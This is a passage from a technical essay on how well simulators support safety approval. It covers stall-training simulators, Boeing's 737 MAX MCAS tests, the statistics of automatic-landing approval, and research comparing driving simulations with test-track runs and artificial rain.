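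For upset training, the simulator's sponsor must also define a validation envelope, the range of angles of attack and sideslip over which flight tests, wind-tunnel measurements or other data support the model. The exercises must stay inside this envelope. The instructor must have information about the envelope, the aircraft's operating limits and the trainee's control inputs, and so could notice a trainee using full rudder even if the simulated recovery looked successful.

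Boeing and the trade group Airlines for America commented that existing models might already be good enough for upset training. The FAA agreed that many might be, but replied that in most cases the companies supplying the models had never given operators the validation envelopes. Without the envelope, an operator could not know whether its exercises stayed inside it.

CAE, a simulator manufacturer, objected to the fixed 10-degree extension because a pilot who recovers correctly reduces the angle of attack at once. The NTSB was concerned that 10 degrees might be too little, because in the 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 the aircraft stalled at about 14 degrees and went 13 degrees beyond that, to 27. The FAA instead measured from about 17.5 degrees, where the stick pusher activated and where it said the pilot should have recognised the stall. By that measure, the peak was about 10 degrees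 beyond the stall. The FAA added that the aircraft reached this peak only after about 30 seconds of repeated wrong responses, and that an instructor should normally stop an exercise well before then. It kept the 10-degree figure, so the margin depends partly on instructors intervening, and the model may be unreliable if they let a mistake continue.

Flight data become scarce in this region. Embraer, an aircraft manufacturer, pointed out that test crews can perform some full stalls only with a safety device such as a tail parachute, which changes the recovery they are trying to measure. The FAA agreed not to demand flight tests where they would be unsafe and to accept data from engineering simulators instead. It had proposed that models of flight beyond the stall could be "type representative", meaning engineers could build them by analysis and have an expert pilot judge the result. When airlines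 and a training company asked what the term meant, the FAA changed the wording to "sufficiently exemplar" of the aircraft to allow pilots to complete the training.

The FAA justified this looser standard by the purpose of the training. A stalled aircraft is so sensitive to small differences that it may behave differently each time. Whether it rolls 10 degrees left or 20 degrees right does not matter, provided that the pilot reduces the angle of attack before correcting the roll. The simulator must still roll if the real aircraft tends to, so that the pilot practises resisting the urge to level the wings first. This argument is good when the aim is to teach a procedure that works however the aircraft rolls. As with the tolerance for taxiing turns, testing an automatic system would need a stricter standard, because its recovery might depend on the size and direction of the roll.

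Dassault, another manufacturer, objected that extrapolating from partial data might make a simulator behave very differently from the aircraft. The FAA replied that nearly all full flight simulators already had some data from full stalls, and that suppliers could declare a model's limitations so that operators would use it only for certain stalls. It also agreed to accept weaker evidence for older simulators, dropping the objective tests of stalls in cruise and turning flight, for which data might not exist, and relying on expert pilots instead.

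Those pilots must have stalled the aircraft itself or one that shares its type rating, although the FAA can approve an alternative if a sponsor cannot find such a pilot. Airlines asked whether experience in another approved simulator would count. The FAA said no, since a pilot who had stalled only simulators could confirm only that they resembled each other. It also resisted requests to reduce the buffet to spare equipment, because buffet is the only distinctive sign of a stall in some aircraft. It made an exception where the shaking could damage the simulator or endanger people. In an FAA experiment with a 737 simulator, all ten test pilots who had stalled the real aircraft stressed the importance of reproducing strong buffet accurately.

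Stall training used flight models outside the range where they were accurate. A model that closely matches normal flight may be wrong once the airflow separates, and testing it in normal flight does not reveal the error. NASA engineers faced the same problem with a debris model during the space shuttle Columbia's last flight.

### The 737 MAX tests without the failed sensor

Boeing's 737 MAX tests bore more directly on certification, because the results supported the safety assessment of the aircraft itself. Boeing had added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software meant to improve the aircraft's handling at high angles of attack. In manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down if either of two sensors indicated too high an angle. A single faulty sensor could trigger it in normal flight. This happened on Lion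 Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 189 and 157 people respectively.

Before certification, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing put pilots in an engineering simulator and moved the simulated stabilizer at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt heavier forces on the control column. Boeing classified the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and that rating determined how strict the system's safety requirements would be.

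The rating depended on an assumption that pilots would recognise the movement and act immediately, either by trimming the aircraft back or by following the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes switching off the electric trim. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume such a response. In the form of the substitution step described earlier, the argument was:

- Parent claim: airline pilots will promptly recognise and counter an unintended MCAS activation.
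- Subclaim: pilots can recognise and counter the same stabilizer movement in the simulator.
- Side-claim: the simulator presents them with the information that they would have in a real activation.

Boeing had not simulated the faulty sensor reading, so its simulator tests also left out the reading's other effects. On both accident flights, the captain's control column began to shake around lift-off, warning of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. MCAS moved the stabilizer only after the crew had retracted the flaps. By then the pilots were dealing with several warnings, none of which directly indicated a problem with the stabilizer.

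Boeing told the NTSB that the tests examined the response to MCAS "regardless of underlying cause". This is a reasonable way to test whether a pilot can return the aircraft to level flight with the column or the trim, because that depends mainly on the forces involved, and a stabilizer movement produces much the same forces whatever caused it. But pilots recognize and diagnose a fault from everything the cockpit presents. Repeating the tests with more pilots would not have shown how a crew responds to all the alerts at once.

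The fault was therefore the choice of test situation, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the simulator's flight model was inaccurate. Testers of automated vehicles can make the same mistake if they simulate the effect of a failure without its cause. For example, they might delete a pedestrian from the driving software's list of detected objects to see whether a backup system brakes. If the real cause would be a failed camera that the backup also uses, the test overstates the protection.

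The NTSB did not establish that a fuller test would have changed the hazard rating. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same sensor fault, worked through three checklists, eventually left the electric trim switched off and landed safely. On the accident flight, the crew countered the automatic movements more than 20 times before losing control. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft still tended to pitch down, and the flight data suggest that they later switched the trim back on. The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

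The NTSB recommended that the FAA require Boeing and other manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany such a failure. It also recommended that the FAA develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A joint FAA and industry study had already reported in 2002 that existing methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory".

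## Automatic landing: approving a controller partly by simulation

When fog hides the runway, many airliners can land without the pilot moving the controls. The autopilot follows two radio beams from the airport's instrument landing system (ILS): the localiser, which marks the runway centreline, and the glide path, which normally slopes down at 3 degrees. Near the ground, the autopilot raises the nose to slow the descent (the flare) and lines the aircraft up with the runway. Before approving such a system, regulators want evidence that it will almost never miss the safe part of the runway, and they accept simulation for much of it. The simulation tests the controller itself, so automatic landing is a closer precedent for an ADS than pilot training is.

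The European rules are in EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for All-weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022). The American equivalent is the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, which replaced *Criteria for Approval of Category III Weather Minima* (1999) in May 2026. The FAA document is guidance, so a manufacturer may propose another method. The two agencies' main figures are almost identical.

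### The touchdown limits and their probabilities

The manufacturer has to show that the aircraft will very rarely touch down outside a box on the runway, land too hard or bank too steeply. The table gives the maximum probabilities per landing from EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022).

| Outcome | All variables vary as expected | One variable (other than wind) held at its worst value |
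|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m past the start of the runway | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touchdown too far along the runway | 1 in 1 million (beyond 823 m) | 1 in 100,000 (beyond 914 m) |
| Outer wheels more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m wide runway | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Load above the structural limit | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wingtip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |

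The last column guards against a system that performs well on average but poorly when, say, the aircraft's weight is at its least favourable value. When wind is the variable held at its worst value, EASA instead adjusts the figures in the middle column according to how often such winds are reported. The FAA does not let the manufacturer reduce the probabilities by arguing that fog is rare and counting the many landings that pilots make by hand. These figures are for a system working as designed, and a separate safety assessment covers breakdowns.

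### Why test landings are not enough

By the 3/n rule, it would take three million landings, none of them short, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one landing in a million is short. A test aircraft making 20 landings a day would need about 400 years. EASA notes that manufacturers have typically flown programmes of 100 landings. If none of those is short, the upper bound on the probability of a short landing is about 3%, which is 30,000 times the one-in-a-million target. Flight tests can directly support a weaker claim. The FAA wants at least 95% of approaches to end in a successful landing, and it expects about 100 test approaches to check this.

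Measuring where each aircraft touches down gives more information than counting misses, but still not enough. Suppose the touchdown points of 100 landings average 400 metres along the runway, with a standard deviation of 70 metres. The 60-metre limit is 4.9 standard deviations short of the average. If touchdown points follow a normal distribution, the probability of landing short is about 0.6 in a million, which passes. But 100 landings only narrow the true standard deviation to between about 61 and 81 metres, with 95% confidence. Across that range, the probability of landing short varies from about 0.02 to 15 in a million.

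The estimate is also sensitive to small departures from a normal distribution. Suppose that 99% of landings have a standard deviation of 70 metres, and the other 1%, in unusual gusts, have a standard deviation of 100 metres around the same average. The overall standard deviation rises by less than half a metre, which is too little for a programme of 100 landings to detect, but the true probability of landing short rises to about 4 in a million, which fails the requirement. The manufacturer therefore needs another reason to believe its estimate of the tail, the rare outcomes far from the average. A simulation can provide one by calculating rare landings from their causes.

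### What the simulation varies

Both agencies require the analysis to cover the aircraft's weight, centre of gravity and flap setting, the wind, and errors in the landing beams. The FAA adds variations in approach speed and in airport conditions such as elevation and runway slope. EASA adds equipment tolerances and has manufacturers investigate the airport conditions separately.

The agencies also publish standard models for the variables that the manufacturer doesn't control. In one of the FAA's three wind models, the steady wind at a height of z metres is U × (0.43 log₁₀ z + 0.57), where U is the wind at 10 metres. If U is a 20-knot headwind, the aircraft meets about 24 knots at a height of 30 metres but only 15.5 at 3 metres. It therefore loses almost 9 knots of headwind, and some lift with it, just before touchdown. The model adds random turbulence with a typical horizontal strength of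 15% of U.

EASA's *Signal-in-space models for approach and landing simulation and fault analysis* (2022) gives the angle of the glide path beam a standard deviation of 2.5%, or 0.075 degrees on a 3-degree slope. At the best airports, the localiser's course has a standard deviation of 1.5 metres at the start of the runway. EASA designed the beam model for low altitude and warns against relying on its results above 150 metres.

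The ground before the runway can affect an automatic landing if the autopilot times its flare with a radio altimeter, which measures height above whatever is below the aircraft. EASA describes an airport with a 6-metre sea wall 60 metres before the runway. An aircraft on a 3-degree glide path that crosses the start of the runway at 15 metres would pass the wall about 18 metres above runway level. Its altimeter reading would drop from 24 metres to 18 almost instantly, although the aircraft had hardly descended. EASA took this case, along with a hilltop runway and a sloping one, from a study of airports with automatic landings.

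In a Monte Carlo simulation, the computer draws a value for each variable from its distribution, simulates the approach, records the touchdown, and repeats. The usual tool, which the FAA calls a "fast-time" simulation, needs no pilot, so it can run much faster than real landings. Three million runs without a short landing would meet the one-in-a-million limit within the simulation. With fewer runs, engineers can fit a curve to the touchdown points and estimate the probability from its tail, but this again requires an assumption about the curve's shape. Simulated touchdown points can differ clearly from a normal distribution, so a cautious analyst chooses a curve that overstates both tails. Engineers can also sample dangerous cases more often and correct for the bias afterwards.

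### How a few flights validate the simulation

According to Airbus' *Flight Tests Videos Autoland* (2023), test crews fly a very large number of approaches, but engineers complete the full assessment in the simulator once flight tests have validated it. Engineers therefore have to use the test landings to show that the simulator predicts landings correctly, which takes far fewer flights than measuring a one-in-a-million rate. They can compare each flight's whole recorded path, including speed, height, descent rate and deviation from the beams, with the simulated one. The FAA also wants them to compare the flight results with the Monte Carlo results.

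Ideally, the crew flies in the strongest steady winds in the simulation, typically a 25-knot headwind, a 15-knot crosswind and a 10-knot tailwind. But such winds are hard to find. According to Air Data News' *Boeing tests 737 MAX 10 autoland system in strong crosswinds*, Boeing's teams spent months preparing those tests, and reliable forecasts were available only a few days before each flight. Both agencies therefore accept at least four landings at 80% or more of the limit, which is 12 knots for a 15-knot crosswind.

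Approval for the last 3 knots then depends on the simulation, and EASA sets conditions for relying on it. The four landings must match the simulation and show that the autopilot had control authority in reserve. The aircraft's weight and balance must be close to the combination that would limit its performance in wind. The simulation must still show a margin at 15 knots. If the autopilot had already used nearly all the available rudder at 12 knots, a close match between flight and simulation would not justify the extrapolation.

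The agencies also limit how far results can be extrapolated to higher airports, where thinner air makes the aircraft fly faster over the ground at the same indicated airspeed. After 10 to 15 test landings at an airport 5,000 feet above sea level, a manufacturer can use simulation to support approval up to 8,000 feet. In the published values, the approved elevation equals 5,500 feet plus half the tested elevation. Tests at 1,000 feet therefore allow 5,000 feet of extrapolation, while tests at 9,000 feet allow only 1,000. At 11,000 feet no extrapolation is allowed, and the manufacturer must test at the elevation it wants approved.

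The argument is weaker when a pilot flies the landing by following guidance on a head-up display, because a simulation with a human pilot cannot run faster than real time. For a new system of this kind, the FAA typically expects at least 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones, although the touchdown limits are the same as for automatic landing. A thousand landings without a miss show only that the miss rate is below about 0.3%. The FAA also warns that a simulator qualified for training pilots may not be accurate enough for this work.

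### What the estimate of the tail assumes

Many of the rare landings in a Monte Carlo simulation can come from combinations of moderately unusual conditions. Three independent conditions that each occur on one landing in 100 will coincide once in a million landings. Test crews can meet each condition separately, and the equations of flight predict their combined effect. The simulation's main advantage over fitting a curve to 100 real touchdowns is that it can use measured forces to calculate a landing that nobody has flown.

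The multiplication is valid only if the conditions are independent. Suppose an aircraft lands short only when a one-in-1,000 wind coincides with a one-in-1,000 beam error. Independent sampling gives a probability of one in a million. But if the airports with the worst beams have such winds on one landing in 100, the true probability is one in 100,000. The standard wind models include one important dependence, the increase in turbulence with steady wind. Other links between variables will be missing unless the manufacturer adds them.

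The evidence for the tails of the distributions is also limited. One of the FAA's wind models uses a sample of about 2,000 landings by British airlines, which would contain about two winds of one-in-1,000 strength and probably none of one-in-10,000 strength. One model sets the strength of vertical turbulence at 10.6% of the steady wind and another at 6.25%, and the manufacturer may choose which to use. In the earlier example, raising the standard deviation from 70 to 81 metres made a short landing more than twenty times as likely, so the choice of wind model could decide whether a system passes.

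Regulators reduce this dependence by restricting how airlines use the system. The aircraft's flight manual lists the wind values used in the statistical analysis, and these can become limits for landing in low visibility. If the limit is a 15-knot crosswind, the simulation need not predict landings in 25 knots, although it must still represent gusts correctly. The test with one variable at its worst value adds protection for variables such as weight, because its limits do not depend on how often that value occurs. For wind, the limits do depend on frequency, so an error in the assumed wind distribution also affects this test. Neither measure helps with a variable that nobody thought to include. The FAA recommends evaluating each aircraft type separately for airports with difficult terrain before the runway.

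### Why the method suits a runway better than a city street

The FAA kept this approach when it replaced its 1999 circular. Its continued use doesn't show how often aircraft miss the touchdown box, and confirming a rate of one in a million in service would again take about three million recorded landings. But engineers have good reasons to trust the simulation for this task. A few variables describe most of what affects the landing, and the important forces can be measured in flight. Small changes in wind or weight usually move the touchdown point only slightly, so a simulation that matches flights under several conditions is likely to be accurate for the conditions between them.

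The runway is also a controlled place. Air traffic controllers keep it clear, and the airport monitors its guidance beams. EASA's model assumes that the monitor at the best-equipped airports reacts within 2 seconds if the localiser's course shifts by more than 6 metres. The model puts the chance of a false localiser or glide path signal at one in two billion landings. If something goes wrong, the crew can usually climb away and try again. The FAA also separately authorises airlines to land in low visibility, under its *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018).

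Some of this still applies to a car in a city, since a developer can validate a model of stopping distance much as an aircraft manufacturer validates a model of touchdown. But the inputs cannot be listed in the same way, because a street scene includes the positions, intentions and appearance of many people and vehicles. No regulator has a standard distribution for pedestrians comparable to the wind models, and a city authority cannot keep pedestrians and other vehicles off the road while the car passes.

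Unlike the wind around a landing aircraft, people near a car react to what it does. If a new version of the software brakes earlier and more gently, pedestrians may learn to step out in front of the car more often. The distribution of encounters then depends on the controller being tested, so data collected with the old version may not be valid for the new one.

The car's sensors also violate the assumption of smooth behaviour. An ILS receiver measures a signal designed to guide landings, with a published error model. A camera-based detector may recognise a pedestrian in one image and miss the same person when the light changes slightly, so agreement at several tested points is much weaker evidence about the points between them. A car can slow down or stop when its software is uncertain, but when a child is already 10 metres ahead, it has no equivalent of an aircraft abandoning its landing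 and climbing away.

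## Simulated driving failures repeated on a test track

Developers of automated vehicles can validate a simulation on a test track, much as an aircraft manufacturer can validate a landing simulation against recorded flights. They re-create a simulated encounter using a real car and a dummy pedestrian, then check whether the car does what the simulator predicted. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment of this kind at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California.

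### From 1,294 simulated encounters to 23 track runs

The test car, a Lincoln MKZ, had cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It ran Apollo 3.5, a January 2019 version of Baidu's open-source driving software. The team scanned and photographed part of the site, built a detailed virtual copy of it (a "digital twin") and loaded this into the open-source simulator LGSVL.

They then wrote a scenario in Scenic, a programming language for describing test situations. The car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road at 1 metre per second, hesitates partway and walks on. Three quantities varied at random: the delay between the car setting off and the pedestrian starting to walk (7 to 15 seconds), the distance the pedestrian walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres), and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds).

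The safety rule required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. The car extends 2.1 metres from its centre to its front bumper, but only 0.95 metres to each side. A pedestrian 2.4 metres from the car's centre is therefore almost touching the car if directly ahead, but has well over a metre to spare if beside it.

A search program drew values for the three quantities, ran each case in the simulator and recorded the smallest distance. Of 1,294 cases, 2% broke the rule. The failures followed no simple pattern, so a few hand-picked tests could easily have missed them. The team used plots of the results to choose two unsafe cases, three "marginal" cases and two "robustly safe" cases. The marginal cases were safe but had settings close to those of unsafe cases, while the robustly safe ones were surrounded by other safe cases. The team left out a second group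 of failures, which had long starting delays, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

At the track, a motor pulled the dummy across the road on a low platform. Eight people spent half a day setting up and half a day testing. They ran each case two to five times.

| Result in simulation | Unsafe track runs | Safe track runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 5 | 3 |
| Marginally safe (3 cases) | 1 | 9 |
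| Robustly safe (2 cases) | 0 | 5 |

The track results matched the simulation in 62.5% of the runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation and 93.3% of the runs of cases that were safe. In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy.

The simulator helped the team find failures. If its verdicts had been unrelated to the track results, and the runs were independent, at least five of the six unsafe runs would have fallen among those eight runs less than 1% of the time. But repeated runs of one case are not fully independent. Counting by case, three of the seven cases were unsafe at least once on the track, including both that the simulator had marked unsafe. That overlap would occur by chance one time in seven.

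The experiment offers much weaker support for trusting a simulated pass. One run in 15 was unsafe, so the true rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence, even if the team had sampled the runs at random from all the safe cases. The false pass is also worrying because the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian on the track, when the simulator had predicted that it would stay at least 5.85 metres away. That predicted margin was larger than in one of the "robustly safe" cases. The only warning was that cases with similar settings had failed in simulation, which suggests that testers should check the results of similar cases as well as a case's own margin.

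### Why the simulator and the track disagreed

Fremont and colleagues listed several possible causes of the differences between the simulated and track runs. GPS error could put the car in a slightly different starting position. An operator started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, so its timing varied. The simulator might misrepresent the car's motion or what its sensors detected. Apollo also ran on different computers in the car and in the laboratory, which could change its reaction times.

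To separate staging errors from the simulator's own errors, the team took four track runs with good position records, worked out when the dummy had moved, and simulated each run five times with those timings. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch between two timed paths, in metres or seconds. The simulated paths differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 on average, and from one another by only 1 to 4. Correcting the dummy's timing therefore left a large difference. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model the slight uphill slope. The starting positions also did not match exactly, because Apollo would not start driving from the real starting position in the simulator. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulation was not yet accurate enough to guarantee anything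 about the real car.

The researchers also replayed the six unsafe track runs to find out what Apollo had done wrong. In the collision, it had failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the dummy would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between giving way and going first. They diagnosed only the track runs, so an unsafe result both in simulation and on the track does not show that the car failed for the same reason in both. If the simulated car had hesitated but the real car had not detected the dummy, an engineer who fixed the hesitation would leave the detection fault in place.

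### Simulations that change from run to run

The five repeat simulations of each track run differed even though their settings were identical. LGSVL is deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or from the connection between the two programs. Software engineers call a test "flaky" if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed.

*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) measured how often simulated driving tests change verdict when rerun. It used randomly generated tests in five set-ups, running several driving systems in the simulators CARLA and BeamNG. Between 1% and 74% of tests changed verdict, depending on the set-up and the requirement. In one CARLA test, the car narrowly avoided a bicycle in one run and hit it in the next, and both runs looked realistic. In another, the car drove normally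 the first time but left the road and crashed into a building on a rerun. Tests limited to lane keeping were the most repeatable.

A single pass in such a simulator is weak evidence. If a test ends in a collision in 10% of runs, a tester needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision. Amini and colleagues found considerably more failures when they ran each test several times and kept the worst result. They also trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests from a single run, which achieved F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) between 82% and 96%. Such classifiers could avoid many reruns, though one trained on one set-up may not work on another.

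Randomness also complicates the comparison between simulator and track. Suppose a test ends in a collision in 30% of runs in both. The simulator then matches the track's collision rate perfectly, but one simulated run and one track run will have different outcomes 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The GoMentum track runs did vary this much. One of the unsafe cases was unsafe in two of its four runs, and in one marginal case the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. For tests like these, the simulator should predict how often the car fails, and testers can check that only by repeating the test both in simulation and on the track.

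More recent work still finds flaky tests, whose results vary between runs. Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn studied them using CARLA in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025). According to the summary in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), about a third of their driving scenarios were potentially flaky, through unintended causes such as bugs and the rendering engine. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) adapts delta debugging, which trims a failing test down to the parts that cause the failure, to flaky tests. It uses two test systems, one of them an autonomous mobile robot. Random algorithms make the results vary in one system, and the infrastructure that runs the tests does so in the other.

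### One warning system in two simulators

Rerunning a test reveals random variation but not an error that the simulator makes every time. Running the same test in a second simulator is an inexpensive way to check for such errors. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) did this with PeVi, a camera-based system that warns drivers about pedestrians. They built nearly the same simple scene in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, with one pedestrian crossing a straight road from the right.

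In each simulator, a search algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to produce 400 dangerous encounters. The team counted a safety violation when the car hit or nearly hit a pedestrian PeVi had not detected. The totals were almost identical, with 229 violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC.

The two simulators produced similar failure rates, but their results matched much less closely on which encounters were dangerous. When the team reran the 229 PreScan violations in Pro-SiVIC, only 78 (34%) were still violations. In 106 others, the car and pedestrian no longer came dangerously close, and in the remaining 45, PeVi detected the pedestrian. In the opposite direction, 212 of the 236 Pro-SiVIC violations (90%) recurred in PreScan. Counting both safe and unsafe results, the simulators matched on 376 of the 400 encounters found in Pro-SiVIC but only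 211 of the 400 found in PreScan.

The scenes were deliberately simple, but the pedestrians still ran differently and wore different clothes, and each simulator had its own models of motion and sensors. Both simulators did support one general conclusion, that PeVi failed in every encounter in which the car was travelling at 72 km/h or more. Borg and colleagues recommended testing in more than one simulator.

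Later researchers have tried to use such disagreements. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) describes a method called digital siblings, which runs lane-keeping tests in two general-purpose simulators and prioritizes failures that occur in both. The pair predicted failures in a digital twin of a small physical car better than either simulator did alone. Because the digital twin is also a simulation, this result does not directly show better predictions of real failures. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) continues this work, which relies on the idea that a result is more trustworthy when simulators agree.

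Relying on agreement between simulators is reasonable when their errors are unrelated. If both simulators model a sloping junction as flat, both may predict the same wrong path for the car. Lambertenghi and colleagues similarly point out, for both kinds of work, that agreement between simulators has not been shown to imply agreement with physical results.

### Lane keeping on small physical cars

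Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared simulation with a physical vehicle in *Mind the Gap!*, using far more runs than the GoMentum team could carry out. They used a Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale electric car, on an 11-metre track with no traffic, and simulated copies of the car and track. Three neural networks steered the car from camera images. The researchers ran 642 single laps, half of them simulated, while a program altered the camera images as the car moved.

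In 570 of the laps, the program added effects such as blur, fog or changes in brightness. The car left the track at some point in similar shares of the simulated and physical laps (69% and 72%). However, it left the track and failed to return in 53% of the simulated laps and 67% of the physical ones, so the simulator understated the rate of serious failures.

In the other 72 laps, the program added a pattern designed to mislead the network, and this time the simulator overstated failures. The car failed in 32 of 36 simulated laps and 22 of 36 physical ones. One network failed in eight of its 12 simulated laps and none of its physical ones. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the natural noise in real images weakens the pattern. A single correction for a simulator that is too easy or too hard would not fix both results.

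Even in normal driving, the car's position in the lane differed significantly between the two environments, although the steering commands were statistically indistinguishable. The physical car followed a less smooth path, perhaps because its motors took time to respond. A test that compared only the networks' outputs would have missed the difference in position.

Stocco and colleagues trained a separate copy of each network for each environment, so the differences do not come from the simulator alone. A developer would normally test the same software in both. To find false passes, they proposed repeating on the track those simulated successes in which the network had been unusually uncertain, and reported that this could halve the number of physical tests. They set the threshold at the median uncertainty, so a reduction of about half was to be expected. The method's value depends on how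 few of the skipped tests would have failed on the track.

### Similar signals and matching verdicts

Testers can judge a simulator by how closely its signals, such as speeds, paths and images, match the real ones, or by whether its tests produce the same verdicts. The GoMentum distances show that these two measures can disagree, because the effect of an error depends on how close the test is to the limit. In one marginal case, the smallest distance was 4.8 metres in simulation and 14.4 metres in one track run. Both results were safe, although the simulator was wrong by almost 10 metres. In one of the unsafe cases, the distances were 1.9 and 3.2 metres, and an error of only 1.3 metres reversed the verdict.

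In *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving*, Volvo Cars engineers Fei, Andersson and Tingberg (2024) compared signals from the same version of an automated driving system run in a simulator and at AstaZero, a test track. In their scenarios, the car approached a stationary vehicle, another vehicle cut in ahead of it, or the vehicle ahead changed lanes to reveal a stationary one. They drove each scenario five times, with a soft, remotely guided dummy car as the target. They then aligned the recordings by distance to the target and adjusted the simulation to match the test car's initial speed and the target's actual path.

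This adjustment removes much of the staging error that complicated the GoMentum comparison, and the preliminary results supported the method. But the developer will also simulate thousands of encounters that have no track recording to adjust them to, so a close match after adjustment is a best case. The simulator also used idealised sensors that reported every visible object, so the comparison tested planning and control but not whether the real sensors would recognise the same objects.

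In *Validation and Plausibilization of X-in-the-Loop Tests for Driving Automation*, Daimler Truck engineers Reisgys, Plaum and colleagues count a simulated run and a track run as equivalent only if they give the same result on every pass/fail criterion and the vehicles' movements are similar enough. The criteria can include whether the truck issued a warning and whether it braked partially or fully. Under the braking criterion, two runs that avoid a collision do not match if the simulated truck brakes partially and the real one needs full braking.

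Reisgys and colleagues decide how similar the movements must be by repeating the same scenario and measuring how much runs with the same results differ. They set the limit to cover 95% of those differences with 95% confidence, which allows for normal variation between runs. They call a check on one pair of runs "plausibilization" and distinguish it from full validation, which needs repeated runs in both environments.

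Most published research on the reality gap does not report safety outcomes such as collisions. In the October 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, only 34 of the 235 studies do, while 107 include sensor or perception comparisons. Although 179 studies (76%) try to reduce the gap, only 61 report metrics from more than one of the four families described earlier, and three cover all four.

The survey's main conclusion is that narrowing a measured gap between simulation and reality does not show that their test verdicts agree. A difference between the two affects the verdict only if it changes what the car does by enough to alter the result. Each step needs its own evidence. This is the survey's interpretation of the literature, and it did not count how many studies had traced every step from a discrepancy to a changed verdict.

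Lambertenghi and colleagues call for collections of paired tests that report how often each kind of disagreement occurs, separately for routine cases and those near the limit. The GoMentum results can be arranged this way, but they cover only seven cases of one manoeuvre. Larger collections would also allow statistical corrections to simulated results.

### What the test track leaves out

The tests at GoMentum and AstaZero used real vehicles, but the surroundings were artificial. GoMentum's urban streets are mostly flat, with fresh paving and clear lane markings, and cars must stay below 30 miles per hour. The scenario contained one car and one pedestrian. The staff knew what would happen and roughly when, so the tests could not show how often such encounters occur or what unexpected events might accompany them.

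The dummy walked in a straight line and followed its programmed timing whatever the car did. This matters for the most common fault in the experiment, in which Apollo kept switching between giving way and going first. A real pedestrian might step back when the car crept forward, which could prevent a collision that happened on the track. Or the pedestrian might take the car's slowing as an invitation to cross, which could cause a collision that the track test did not produce.

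In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, even though the manufacturer had designed it to look like a person to the car's sensors. Apollo might also have missed a real person in the same position, or it might have had trouble only with the dummy. Repeating the test with the same dummy would not show which is true, so engineers would have to compare how the car's sensors and software respond to dummies and to real people at the same distances and in the same light.

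## Artificial rain and synthetic images: testing what the sensors see

As with the dummy pedestrian, the question with artificial rain and synthetic camera images is whether the system responds to them as it would to the real thing. Human observers are poor judges of this. Spray that looks like a downpour can affect a lidar differently from natural rain, and a neural network may interpret a lifelike picture using details that no real photograph contains. In 2026, two groups of researchers compared such substitutes with real measurements.

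### Why equal rainfall can have unequal effects

Test sites usually describe rain by its intensity, the depth of water that falls in an hour, but the effect on a lidar beam depends on the size and number of drops in its path. Suppose a sprinkler produces drops half as wide as natural ones. Each holds an eighth as much water, so the same volume makes eight times as many drops. Each blocks a quarter as much light, so together they block twice as much. If they also fall at half the speed, each stays in the beam twice as long, and the artificial rain blocks four times as much light as natural rain of the same intensity.

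The intensity of artificial rain may not match the setting. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from two European test sites. At CARISSMA in Germany, a setting of 50 mm/h produced an average of about 31 mm/h. At the PAVIN platform in France, a setting of 175 mm/h produced about 139 mm/h, while a setting of 17 mm/h produced slightly more than that.

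Xia and colleagues studied the drizzle setting of a single test lane with overhead nozzles. They measured the rain at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. At each point, a laser instrument recorded the size and speed of the drops, which the team sorted into 32 size classes by 32 speed classes. For comparison, they had more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain, collected over a year in Zhengzhou, China.

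In natural rain, larger drops fall faster. Some parts of the lane showed this pattern, but others had many small, slow drops, perhaps because the nozzles broke the water into mist.

### How to calculate the equivalent rainfall

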